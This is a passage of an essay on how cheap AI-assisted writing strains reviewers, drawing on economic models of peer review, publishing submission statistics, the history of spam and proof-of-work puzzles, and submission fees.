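Suppose the gain is worth $1,000 and each extra page costs $50 to draft. Demanding 20 extra pages is then enough to deter the weak researcher. If AI cuts the cost of a page to 50 cents, the editor has to demand 2,000 extra pages, which would take a reviewer about 167 hours to read at five minutes a page. Achim proves in general that, as drafting gets cheaper, keeping a fixed gap between the reviews that strong and weak projects receive eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

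The editor can save time by narrowing the gap between how deeply strong and weak projects are reviewed. Reviewing strong projects less deeply makes them less attractive to imitate, and reviewing weak projects more deeply reduces the incentive to disguise them as strong ones. But both changes take reviewers' time away from the work where an extra hour would establish the most knowledge. In some cases the editor eventually treats all projects alike.

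Reviewers in the model are volunteers, and they give more time when each hour establishes more knowledge. As their hours become less productive, they volunteer less time, which further reduces the total knowledge established. Achim calls the result the *verification bottleneck*. Once drafting takes little enough effort, reducing that effort further can no longer increase the time reviewers give or the knowledge they verify, and may reduce both. This happens even though the editor always chooses the best available policy.

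The bottleneck occurs only when quality is hidden. If the editor could see how good each project was, nobody could gain by imitation, and easier drafting would never reduce reviewer time or verified knowledge. It could increase both, because researchers would write up some good projects that had previously required too much effort. The model holds the number of researchers fixed, so the damage comes from the editor's loss of information and would occur even without more authors.

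The model simplifies in ways that matter in practice. It assumes that AI reduces the effort of drafting but not of reviewing. It also assumes that researchers value scrutiny, but someone who has written a weak paper may well hope that nobody looks closely. Even within the model, society as a whole could be better off, because research takes less effort to produce. Achim's remedies include better information about quality before review begins and fees that rise with scope.

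### Can strong producers still stand out?

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about information, though not about effort. In its model, young workers show their ability through the amount of work they submit. They can make it themselves or buy AI output that employers cannot distinguish from the workers' own. Abler workers produce more for the same effort. There is always an outcome in which employers can still tell workers of different ability apart.

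The amount of submitted work then has to rise steeply with ability. Among workers who buy some of their output, pay rises by exactly what the extra work costs to buy, so someone who buys more output to look more able gains nothing. The most able workers buy nothing, but they have to submit more than everyone below them. If AI is moderately expensive, they work harder than they did before it existed.

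This outcome is fragile because a worker who gains nothing by imitating someone abler also loses nothing by it. Cetemen and Ozdenoren find other outcomes in which employers cannot tell the least able workers apart. Very cheap AI also removes the extra burden on abler workers, because they too buy their output instead of working for it. As the price of AI approaches zero, so does everyone's effort, while the amount of work submitted grows without limit. When that work has no value except as a signal, as with a student's essay, and employers can still tell workers apart, being able to buy AI output makes most workers worse off and none better off.

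A 20-page draft costs 53 cents, so ordinary reports are probably closer to the very cheap case. Work that needs thousands of agents may still be expensive enough for the moderate-cost case. Employers in this model learn how much each worker submitted without spending any time on it, so they can handle any amount. Because Achim's reviewers have to examine the additional material, they can't rely on volume to separate strong from weak.

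An evaluator may do better with a different signal. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models producers who can offer both AI-assisted work and evidence that AI can't easily replace. If they can supply enough of that evidence, it is sufficient to tell strong producers from weak ones. Otherwise, telling them apart also depends on the AI-assisted work.

The official could, for instance, question each consultant by telephone for ten minutes. Consultants who forwarded a report unread might need hours of study to prepare, while those who understand their report might need none. That restores the difference in effort that Spence's condition requires, at least until consultants can use a model to supply answers during the call. Calling all 80 would take the official more than 13 hours, far less than the 320 needed to check their reports, but each additional consultant who sends a report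 would add another ten minutes.

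## Effort as a limit on how much arrives

A ten-minute telephone call stops being a practical test if too many consultants send reports. A thousand calls would take the official 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Before AI, few people would spend 80 hours on a report without a good chance that somebody would read it, so the effort of writing kept the number of reports near what officials could handle. Effort would have limited the number even if it had been unrelated to quality.

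### Why producers send too much

Suppose a town pays $5,000 for each pipe report that its official has checked and found sound. The official has 40 hours, enough to check ten reports, and picks ten at random if more arrive. Assume every report is sound, so the official can't use effort to judge quality. If a report costs $4,000 to write, 12 consultants will send one, since each has a 10 in 12 chance of earning $5,000. A thirteenth would push the expected payment below $4,000. If a report costs $50, 1,000 consultants will send one by the same calculation, and the official can check only one report in a hundred.

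*Congestion* is the loss that each extra submission imposes on the others by using up limited reviewing time. When 100 reports are waiting, a consultant who sends one more has about a 10 percent chance of being read, and so can expect $495 for $50 of work. The other hundred consultants together lose the same $495, because the official still reads only ten reports. The newcomer has no reason to consider that loss, since it falls on others. If the official instead divided the 40 hours equally among 1,000 reports, each would get 2.4 minutes, too little for a proper check.

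Nobody set the effort required to produce work at a level that suited reviewers. In science, production and review still stayed roughly in step, partly because authors and reviewers are largely the same people. If every paper needs three reviews, a researcher who writes two papers a year alone can do their share by reviewing six, but one who writes 24 with AI would have to review 72.

arXiv, the largest preprint server, used to rely on this limit. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that before AI there was an easily discernible limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers. Boboris says volunteer moderators restricted anyone who went well above it, but now considers that limit "up for debate".

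### Submissions and reviewers in 2026

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double and then almost doubled again in two. The papers of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. In October arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, even though it had just capped how many each author could submit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

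Journal publishers report similar growth. RELX (2026), the parent company of Elsevier, told investors that article submissions rose by over 20 percent in the first half of 2026. RELX (2025) had also reported a rise of over 20 percent a year earlier, so submissions grew by at least 44 percent in two years, while the number of articles Elsevier published grew by about 18 percent. Springer Nature's submissions rose by more than 30 percent in 2025, to 3.1 million, and it published 539,000 primary research articles.

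Submissions grew more slowly in 2025 at the journals that use ScholarOne, a manuscript-handling system. Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reports 3.86 million submissions for that year, up only 7 percent, but submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025. All these publishers count submissions, not distinct papers, so a manuscript that three journals reject before a fourth accepts it counts four times. Part of the increase may therefore come from authors resubmitting rejected papers.

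Submissions to AI conferences have been growing for longer. Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, report that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, and those to ICLR from 490 to 11,672. Much of that growth must come from more people entering the field, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. But some recent increases have been very fast. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number. Jessica, in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, reported in June 2026 that the latest submission round of ACL, a conference on language technology, drew over 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the round before. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, was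 receiving 500 papers every 19 days, compared with every 60 days or so in the past.

Editors also find it harder to recruit reviewers. Reviewers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 but only 22 percent by 2025, according to ScholarOne data summarised in NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). American Nurse's *The Writing Mind* reports that an editor now sends an average of 4.5 invitations to get one reviewer, up from 2.3 in 2018.

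Scientists probably still accept about as many review invitations in total as they did in 2018, or slightly more, because the number of invitations has more than doubled. But the pool of reviewers has grown by 54 percent, so the average reviewer agrees to roughly a third fewer reviews.

Organisers can still find reviewers if they look widely enough. AAAI, for example, tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people in one year. But a conference that needs so many reviewers so quickly can hardly be as selective about whom it asks.

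### How noisy review attracts more papers

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model what happens when reviewers become overloaded. An elite journal in their model has space for a fixed number of papers. Authors have a rough idea of how good their own papers are, and they submit if

chance of acceptance × value of publication ≥ cost of submitting.

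If the effort of submitting a paper is a tenth of the value of publication, authors submit whenever they see at least a 10 percent chance of acceptance. Only this ratio matters, so halving the effort has the same effect as doubling the value of publication.

The loop begins when more papers arrive, for either reason. Editors have to ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less suitable ones, so reviews become less accurate. Suppose a paper falls one point short of the journal's bar on some scale of quality. If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of half a point around the true quality, the paper has about a 2 percent chance of getting in by luck, which is too low for its author to submit it. If reviewers' errors double, the chance rises to 16 percent, and the author submits the paper. Other authors make the same calculation, so still more papers arrive and reviews become even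 less accurate.

The journal has fixed space, so it then raises its standard for acceptance, which removes some of the weak paper's advantage. Less accurate review still increases submissions overall. The assumption that overloaded reviewers make more mistakes has some support in data. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) bases a similar assumption on reviews at ICLR.

Bergstrom and Gross find that the loop can settle at a higher level of submissions rather than end in collapse, and that a one-off surge eventually fades, though more slowly than it would if reviewers stayed accurate. The load is heavier when there are several elite journals, because authors can send a rejected paper to the next one. If reviews are noisy, authors learn little about their paper from a rejection, so they have more reason to keep trying.

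In an extreme version of the model, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try any number of journals. Only those with the best papers submit, and they keep trying until a journal accepts. Reviewers reject papers only to deter authors with weaker ones. If submitting costs a fifth of the reward, the weakest paper that gets published needs five attempts on average. If the cost halves, it needs ten, so reviewers do twice as much work on it, but the journals publish the same papers as before.

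AI reduces only part of the cost of submitting, though. In the model, this cost includes the delay from trying an elite journal before publishing elsewhere, and a faster writer still has to wait for a decision.

### What could break the loop

Editors can reject weak papers without sending them to reviewers, a practice called desk rejection. In Bergstrom and Gross's simulations of a single journal, this made authors, readers and reviewers all better off. How much better off depended on how well the editor could judge papers without reviewers. Hansen reports that editors desk-reject 2.49 manuscripts for every one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022.

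Journals that share reviewers probably still desk-reject too few papers. An editor who requests a review gets all the benefit, but the request leaves that reviewer with slightly less time for every other journal. Editors therefore cause congestion for one another, as authors do. An AI company that runs both the agents and the review of their work suffers all the effects of congestion itself, but its teams could recreate the problem if they all rely on the same few senior engineers.

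Journals could also pay reviewers, which would help journals recruit more good reviewers as submissions rise. Bergstrom and Gross think this could break the loop, and modest payments have sped up reviews in experiments. But payment may put off people who review out of a sense of duty, and a journal that started paying might struggle to return to volunteers.

Liu and Tan are more pessimistic about adding reviewers. In their extension of the model, once submitting becomes easy enough, submissions suddenly jump until almost every author submits. In their simulations, even doubling reviewing capacity does not reverse this jump, but roughly halving the baseline variance of reviewers' errors can.

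Liu and Tan's result is a weaker objection to paying reviewers than it seems. In their example of a collapse, submissions are about 2.6 times what reviewers can handle, so doubling capacity would still leave reviewers overloaded. They also use the same number for both reviewing capacity and the number of papers accepted, so adding reviewers automatically means accepting more papers. Bergstrom and Gross, by contrast, want to recruit accurate reviewers before quality falls, without publishing more papers. Neither model shows how close real journals are to a tipping point; Liu and Tan chose their parameters for illustration.

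Other remedies would reduce the number of reviews each paper needs. Editors could judge revised papers themselves instead of sending them back to reviewers, and a journal that rejects a paper could pass its reviews to the next journal. Universities could reward publishing in elite journals less, but no university or journal can change that reward alone. A journal could also make submitting harder or more expensive, though it might lose good authors to competitors.

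Individual reviewers can do little to improve matters. In the model in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), careful review and exploratory research sustain each other, and so do superficial review and research designed to get accepted. Once superficial review is common, a reviewer who reads carefully has to work harder, and a researcher who does exploratory work may get little credit for it.

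### Ignore, check or trust

Overloaded readers can also save time by deciding whom to check. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, works out how they would do this if they knew each author's reputation, defined as the probability *ρ* that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct paper brings a benefit *V*, and using an incorrect one does damage *D*. A check costs *c* and always reveals whether the paper is correct. The reader has three options:

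- ignore the paper, which is worth 0
- check it and use it only if it is correct, which is worth ρV − c
- trust it without checking, which is worth ρV − (1 − ρ)D.

The best choice is to ignore authors whose reputation is below c/V, trust those at or above 1 − c/D, and check everyone in between. If checking takes too much effort, nobody is worth checking.

The term *c* is the value of whatever else readers could have done with their attention. It rises when more papers compete for that attention, even if each check still takes four hours. Suppose V is 1 and D is 2. If an author has a reputation of 0.4, a check is worth 0.1 when *c* is 0.3, so the reader checks. When *c* is 0.5, the check is worth −0.1, and the reader ignores the paper. If the author's reputation is 0.8, trusting the author without checking is worth 0.4. A check is worth 0.5 when *c* is 0.3 but only 0.3 when *c* is 0.5, so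 at 0.5 the reader believes the author without checking.

The table assumes that reputations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that authors gain 1 from each paper they write and another 1 if readers use it.

| | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | Writing is almost free (c near 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers ignore authors | below 0.30 | below 0.50 | below 0.67 |
| Readers check authors | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.75 | almost none |
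| Readers trust authors | above 0.85 | above 0.75 | above 0.67 |
| Share of papers checked | 59% | 29% | close to 0 |
| Errors among trusted papers | 7.5% | 12.5% | 17% |

Kuhle shows that the checking cost depends on a single ratio:

(cost of writing × readers' total attention) ÷ attention needed for one check.

The ratio is about 0.87 when c is 0.3 and 0.41 when c is 0.5. If nothing else changes, the effort needed to write a paper therefore has to fall by only a little over half to move readers from one column to the other. Readers with time to check 1,000 papers would face about 1,700 in the first case and 3,500 in the second.

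Since only the ratio of writing effort to the attention needed for a check matters, faster checking can more than offset easier writing. In Kuhle's example, the ratio starts at 0.75. If the effort of writing halves while the attention needed for a check falls to a quarter, the ratio doubles to 1.5, and readers have time to check everything. If checking doesn't get faster, the ratio falls to 0.375, and readers check fewer authors than before.

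In the pipe example, writing time fell from 80 hours to one. To keep checking the same range of consultants, the official would have to do the four-hour check in three minutes, or the town would need 80 times as much reviewing time. The proportional rule also allows three minutes, but under that rule the official stops reading when the time is up, whereas Kuhle's result requires a three-minute check as good as the four-hour one. Kuhle also considers whether AI could do the reading, and warns that an AI reviewer may share the errors of AI-written papers.

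Reputation already affects how referees judge papers. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees read the same paper under different names. When the paper named only a Nobel laureate, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent when it was anonymous and 65 percent when it named only a junior co-author. The experiment shows that reputation influences referees even when they check the work, but not that receiving many more papers makes them rely on it more.

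The model probably understates the harm to newcomers. It keeps reputations fixed, so it leaves out the fact that a real author whom everyone ignores has no way to earn a better one. Trusted authors might also become careless once nobody checks them, particularly as they have the most to gain from writing more (in the example, they write twice as many papers as ignored authors). The error rate among trusted papers could then exceed 17 percent.

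### When the extra work is good

In Kuhle's paper, authors are as reliable after writing becomes easy as before. Readers still run out of time, because valid papers need checking too. The official had the same problem, because 1,000 consultants wrote sound $50 reports. Rejecting every faulty report would still have left those 1,000 to read.

Some of the growth in scientific publishing does seem to come from real research. Jisc (2026), a British non-profit that provides digital services to universities, studied this growth with Elsevier. They found that the number of articles had grown by an average of 5.1 percent a year over five decades, to more than four million in 2025, and that the increase closely tracked research investment and the number of researchers. But submissions have grown faster than published articles, so this doesn't show that the recent surge in submissions is equally good.

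The rise in desk rejections is also ambiguous. Hansen takes it as a sign that the surge is not a scientific renaissance, but editors may reject a paper only because they have nobody to review it. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) quotes a letter from a journal that did this. The editors blamed a dramatic increase in submissions over the previous few months and did not criticize the paper. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in the previous six months.

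Even a perfect filter would reduce the number of papers only temporarily. If half of arXiv's papers were worthless and it could remove them without any effort, its monthly intake would fall to about the level of September 2024. At the recent rate of growth, it would be back above 40,000 by late 2028. Reviewers therefore need a way to choose among sound papers as well as a way to filter out bad ones.

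*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes such a method for conferences and tests it in a model. People who have submitted papers sort short summaries of other papers, at perhaps ten an hour, as part of a process that also includes full reviews. Reviewing capacity can therefore grow with the number of submitters. In the model, the method outperforms today's system until the submitters' judgments are about six times as noisy as those of current reviewers. The model includes no low-effort submissions, so the results may not hold if many submissions are careless. Nobody has yet tested the method's defences against authors who try to game the sorting.

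Whether unread work is a loss depends on whether it covers the same subject as the work that gets read. A town with 1,000 sound reports on the same pipes probably needs only a few, and an official can leave the rest unread without judging them bad. But if 1,000 sound papers each describe a different disease, leaving any one unread could deprive somebody of a treatment.

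## Spam and proof-of-work

Email users had this problem long before AI could write reports. A spammer can send the same advertisement to another million people for almost nothing, so the effort of writing it hardly limits how many messages arrive. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated that the average email user received about 80 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones a day.

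Computer scientists proposed restoring the limit artificially. In a *proof-of-work* scheme, the sender's computer must solve a puzzle before the recipient accepts the message. Solving the puzzle takes a lot of computation, but checking the solution takes little. Such schemes never became common for email, for reasons that also matter to anyone who hopes to control AI-generated work by restoring the difficulty of producing it.

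### Why spam pays

In 2004, spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents a message. By Laurie and Clayton's estimate, about one message in 33,000 led to a sale, so each sale cost the advertiser about $1.67. Many products earned far more than that per sale. A mortgage company would pay $50 for the name of an interested customer, and one fake medicine sold for $59.95 but cost $2.50 to make.

Spam can be profitable even when almost nobody buys. In spring 2008, a network of hijacked computers called Storm sent almost 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy. Computer scientists who had infiltrated the network redirected the links to a harmless copy of the shop, where 28 visitors tried to buy something. Their purchases would have brought in $2,732, or less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Hiring a spammer to send that many messages would have cost more than $25,000. The campaign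 probably made money only because Storm's operators sent the messages themselves, using other people's computers.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore costs its recipients $100 for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio must be higher, because the losses cover only one country and the revenue is before expenses. In the pipe example, by contrast, a consultant who sent one more report expected to earn about as much as the other consultants lost. Because spam does so much harm for so little gain, even a crude deterrent could be worthwhile if it stopped much more spam than ordinary mail.

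### Paying with computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that the sender's computer do a moderately hard calculation for every message. The aim was to deter bulk mail without charging people postage for notes to friends.

The sender's program combines the message, the time and the recipient's address, and *hashes* the result. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, and the slightest change to the text produces an unrelated number. The program then solves a puzzle based on that number and sends the answer with the message. The recipient's program computes the same hash and checks the answer. If the answer is wrong or the time is too far from the current time, it discards the message.

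One of their puzzles is to find a number whose square, when divided by a given prime, leaves the hash as the remainder. If the prime is 23 and the hash is 13, an answer is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which is 23 + 13. The recipient can check this with one multiplication. With a prime of about 300 digits, every known method of finding the answer takes roughly a thousand multiplications or more. A larger prime widens the gap between solving and checking.

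A spammer who writes to a million people must solve a million puzzles, because each address produces a different hash. Solving many puzzles together must also save no computation. Recipients could exempt their friends and any mailing lists they had joined. For other private letters, Dwork and Naor thought it might be acceptable for the calculation to take time in proportion to the time spent writing. That is close to the proportional rule, with the computer's effort added to the writer's.

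Adam Back independently proposed a simpler scheme in 1997, described in Back's *Hashcash* (2002). It works in three steps:

1. The sender's program writes a short line of text, the stamp, which contains the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number.
2. The program hashes the stamp. If the result starts with enough zeros, the stamp is valid. Otherwise the program changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
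3. The recipient's program hashes the stamp once and counts the zeros. It also checks that the address is right, that the time is recent and that nobody has used the stamp before.

The fastest known way to find a valid stamp is trial and error. Each binary digit of the hash has an even chance of being zero, so finding a stamp whose hash needs 20 zeros takes about a million (2^20) attempts on average. Each additional zero doubles the sender's work, but the recipient still computes only one hash.

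Spammers can't use the same stamp for two people, because each stamp contains the recipient's address. They can't use it twice on the same person either, because the recipient's program keeps a list of used stamps until they expire. But they could spend a year preparing stamps that all carry the same future date. To prevent this, Back suggests adding something to each stamp that nobody can know in advance, such as that week's winning lottery numbers.

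### How hard would the puzzle have to be?

Laurie and Clayton calculated how long a puzzle would have to take to stop spam, first for spammers who buy their own computers. They assumed that a computer costs up to $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection. A spammer who runs 100 computers and wants to make $100 a day needs each one to bring in $2 a day, $1 to cover its cost and $1 in profit. If each message brings in 0.005 cents, each computer has to send 40,000 messages a day. A puzzle that takes only 2.2 seconds per message would prevent that.

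But if spam became scarcer, spammers could charge more. They had once charged as much as 0.1 cents a message, and many advertisers could afford that again, since a sale would then cost them about $33. At that price, each computer would have to send only 2,000 messages a day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 2,000 seems to leave a 33-fold margin. But a spammer can buy computers that solve puzzles quickly, while other people use whatever they own. A calculation that took ten seconds on a fast desktop could take over an hour on a handheld computer. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003), in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, reduced this gap with a puzzle that depends on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed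 does. Their puzzle took only about four times as long on a slow television set-top box as on a fast workstation. Even that difference would reduce the 33-fold margin to about eightfold.

Laurie and Clayton's second calculation concerns spammers who hijack other people's computers. These spammers pay nothing for computing, so only time limits them. Reducing spam to 1 percent of the world's 25 billion legitimate messages a day would mean limiting a million hijacked computers to 250 million messages a day in total, or 250 each. The puzzle for each message would therefore have to take 346 seconds.

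At Laurie and Clayton's prices, a second of computing cost a little over a thousandth of a cent, more than the Storm campaign earned per pharmacy message. Requiring a one-second puzzle for each message would have made the campaign unprofitable for anyone who had to buy computers, but it would only have slowed Storm down, because Storm used hijacked ones.

Laurie and Clayton examined a day's outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider to see how many honest senders proof-of-work puzzles would obstruct.

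| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Spam per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Margin over average legitimate use | about 8-fold | about 4-fold |
| Customers obstructed, by daily count | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers obstructed, by hourly count | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because spammers can run computers day and night, while many people switch theirs on shortly before sending mail. Both counts may include some mailing lists, which recipients could exempt, but they also include businesses that have to write to many customers.

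Reducing spam further, to 0.1 percent of legitimate mail, would be impossible this way because each hijacked computer could be allowed only 25 messages a day, fewer than the average uncompromised computer sends. The results also depend heavily on the number of hijacked computers, and Laurie and Clayton acknowledge that global estimates of virus infections were little more than guesses. If five million computers were hijacked, even the 1 percent target would allow each only 50 messages a day.

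Back objected that recipients could demand stamps only from people who had never written to them. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that such approaches might well change the calculations but would add many complications, and that proof-of-work alone could not be a complete solution.

### Harder puzzles for suspicious senders

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, proposed giving harder puzzles to new senders and to those caught sending spam. In their main example, a hard puzzle takes 350 seconds and an easy one takes 10. A new sender moves to easy puzzles after several messages without detected spam. Whenever a filter detects spam, the sender's next 14 messages require hard puzzles.

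Liu and Camp assumed that the filter catches 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate messages. Spammers then face hard puzzles almost every time, and spend 349 seconds per message on average. Honest senders solve about 99 easy puzzles for every 14 hard ones, so their average is

(99 × 10 + 14 × 350) ÷ 113 ≈ 52 seconds,

which matches the result of Liu and Camp's simulation.

The scheme is no improvement against spammers who buy their own computers, because a 43-second puzzle for everybody would deter them with less work for honest senders. It helps a great deal against hijacked computers, because it limits each one to about 250 messages a day while an honest computer can send about 1,660. A 346-second puzzle for everybody would limit honest computers to 250 as well.

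A shorter punishment would be even easier on honest senders. In another of Liu and Camp's examples, hard puzzles take 410 seconds and easy ones take 10. Honest senders spend an average of 47 seconds per message if the punishment lasts ten messages, but only 14 if it lasts one. Spammers still spend 402 seconds per message under the one-message punishment, as long as the filter catches 98 percent of spam. The longer punishment becomes useful when the filter is poor. If the filter caught only half the spam, spammers would spend about 210 seconds per message under a one-message punishment, compared with 374 under a ten-message one.

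The averages leave out the work required of newcomers. If newcomers must solve hard puzzles for their first 14 messages, their computers have to work for 82 minutes before they can send email at normal speed. Liu and Camp thought it reasonable to be suspicious of newcomers, because the security company CipherTrust had found that over 95 percent of email from unfamiliar internet addresses was malicious.

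The scheme also depends on a filter that already identifies most spam. In 2004 there were almost two spam messages for every legitimate one. A filter that catches 99 percent of that spam reduces it to about 2 percent of legitimate mail without any puzzles. With puzzles, though, a sender whom the filter wrongly suspects can still get mail through by doing more work, whereas an ordinary filter might discard it.

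CircleID, a website about the internet industry, published a reply arguing that spammers would adapt. They had many hijacked computers in reserve and could look for those with good reputations. This would gain them little if the filter caught the first spam message immediately, but if detection took an hour, a trusted computer could send 360 messages with easy puzzles, more than the scheme is supposed to allow a spammer in a day. The computer's owner would then face the hard puzzles, and enough angry owners might force providers to abandon the scheme. CircleID also reports that Dwork, one of the inventors of proof-of-work, agreed in conversation that hijacked computers had made it unusable.

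In the discussion below the reply, a reader pointed out that most people send mail through their internet provider's server, which could do the puzzles for them. The reply's author answered that such a provider could limit its customers' mail with a timer instead of puzzles.

Proof-of-work would have been hard to introduce even if it had been sound in theory. A recipient who insists on stamps loses mail from everyone who doesn't use them, and one who also accepts unstamped mail still lets spam through. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) suggests low adoption as a possible reason the puzzles were not effective. In Microsoft's Penny Black scheme, a central server issued a ticket for each message. Liu notes that, depending on how Microsoft set it up, this could have shown the company who was writing to whom, which its competitors would hardly have agreed to.

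### What kept spam out of inboxes

Email providers and security companies protected their users mainly with automatic filters and records of senders' behaviour. As Liu describes, early systems relied on lists of internet addresses to block or trust. Later ones scored each message on how likely it was to be spam, and most judged senders by the average of past reports about them. Some also considered who a sender usually corresponded with.

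By 2004, the best commercial filters could reduce spam to about 6 messages for every 100 legitimate ones a user received. In the Storm pharmacy campaign in 2008, receiving servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages. Of the messages sent to test accounts, fewer than one in 10,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail.

This did not stop spammers from sending. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) puts spam at 80 to 90 percent of all email in the preceding years, with signs of a modest decline in 2012. Filtering also cost money, but Rao and Reiley argue that spam would have cost much more than $20 billion a year if companies had not invested in stopping it.

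Spam filters succeeded because they made checking a message take almost as little effort as sending one. Spammers send millions of people nearly the same message, so a filter that recognises one copy can reject the rest without checking whether the advertised pills work. The official can't sort pipe reports as easily. A filter might identify copies of the same report or senders with a bad record, but it would not detect a reservoir counted twice in an original, well-written report.

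### Puzzles against AI crawlers

Website operators have revived proof-of-work against AI crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Anubis, free software that the programmer Xe Iaso released in 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before the website delivers a page. The browser then keeps a pass, so it doesn't have to solve a new puzzle for every page.

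Back had described a similar version of Hashcash for protecting servers. The server gives each visitor a new puzzle, so no one can prepare answers in advance, and it can make the puzzles harder when it is busy. Back warned that this would favor fast processors, because visitors would get access roughly in proportion to their computing power. An AI company could therefore get far more access than someone reading on an old phone.

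If a puzzle takes two seconds on a processor that rents for 5 cents an hour, a crawler could solve a million puzzles for about $28. It could copy more than a million pages for that price, because each solved puzzle gives access to several. A million ten-minute puzzles would cost about $8,300, but human readers would leave long before the page appeared.

Anubis can still keep out a crawler that cannot run the puzzle at all, which may help a small website whose server is overloaded. This protection depends on the crawler's limitations and hardly at all on the price of computing, so it would end once the crawler's operator fixed those limitations.

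### What a solved puzzle proves

A valid stamp proves that somebody's computer probably did a certain amount of work. The sender needs only to think the message worth sending, although Dwork and Naor hoped the stamp would show that the sender thought it worth receiving. A fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars can justify more computing than a stranger with a helpful correction, so a puzzle removes the least profitable spam first and may leave the most harmful.

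The puzzle also does not signal quality, because it takes the same work whether the producer is careful or careless. A Hashcash stamp does not depend on the message. Dwork and Naor's version includes the message in the hash, but nonsense takes no longer to process than a sound argument. The recipient can verify the work done on a puzzle, but none of that work goes into the text. LessWrong's old rule of a minute per 50 words at least required human effort on the text itself, though moderators could not verify it.

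Puzzles also work better against spam than against submissions that could earn their producers a lot. At Laurie and Clayton's prices, the 346-second puzzle costs 0.4 cents, about 500 times what one of Storm's pharmacy messages earned. That cost would hardly matter to a consultant with a 1 percent chance of a $5,000 payment.

To reduce the number of pipe reports from 1,000 to 12, the town would have to raise the cost of a report from $50 to $4,000. A puzzle that added the other $3,950 would take one of Laurie and Clayton's computers almost 11 years to solve. The official would have far fewer reports to choose from, but the consultants' total spending would fall only from $50,000 to $48,000. Most of the $50,000 goes on reports nobody reads, and nearly all of the $48,000 would go on useless computing. A fee of $3,950 would reduce the number of reports just as much, and the town would keep the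 money.

Producers who use AI also tend to have plenty of computing power. An engineer who writes a report by hand on an old laptop could wait much longer for a stamp than a company that already rents thousands of processors for its agents. A company that wants its own agents to submit less work for review can simply limit them, as the email provider could with a timer.

Dwork and Naor regretted that the calculation served only as a deterrent, and hoped someone would find a way to make it useful. The consultant could, for example, spend the same computing time testing the report's own calculations. The official would then learn something about the pipes, provided there was a quick way to confirm the test results.

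## Submission fees, deposits and rewards

If the town charged consultants a fee instead of setting them a puzzle, it could use the money to hire a second official. Under some conditions, fees also most strongly deter producers who expect to fail, because they have the least reason to pay.

### How a fee screens authors

Suppose that getting a paper into a journal is worth $2,000 to its author. Strong authors succeed 30 percent of the time and weak authors 2 percent, so a submission is worth an average of $600 to a strong author and $40 to a weak one. The table shows the average amount each has left after costs.

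| | Paper costs $200 to produce | Paper costs $2 | Paper costs $2, plus a $100 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong author | $400 | $598 | $498 |
| Weak author | −$160 | $38 | −$62 |

The $200 production cost kept weak authors from submitting. When production costs $2, they submit, but the $100 fee deters them again. Strong authors pay the fee and are still $98 better off than before AI. They are also 15 times as likely as weak authors to get something for the fee.

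Suppose there are 100 strong authors and 900 weak ones, and each review takes $200 worth of time. Without a fee, the journal spends $200,000 worth of time on reviews and accepts 48 papers, 18 of them from weak authors. With the fee, reviewing takes $20,000 worth of time, and the $10,000 in fees covers half of that. The journal loses the 18 papers, but finding each one required reviewing 50 submissions from weak authors.

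A fee also gives producers a reason to check their own work. Suppose an author has 100 AI-written drafts and knows that ten are strong, but not which ten. An unread draft earns $96 on average, so without a fee the author does best to send all 100 unread. With a $100 fee, each unread draft loses $4 on average, but finding the ten strong drafts and sending only those earns $5,000 after fees. Checking is therefore worth up to $50 a draft, enough to pay for an hour of the consultant's time.

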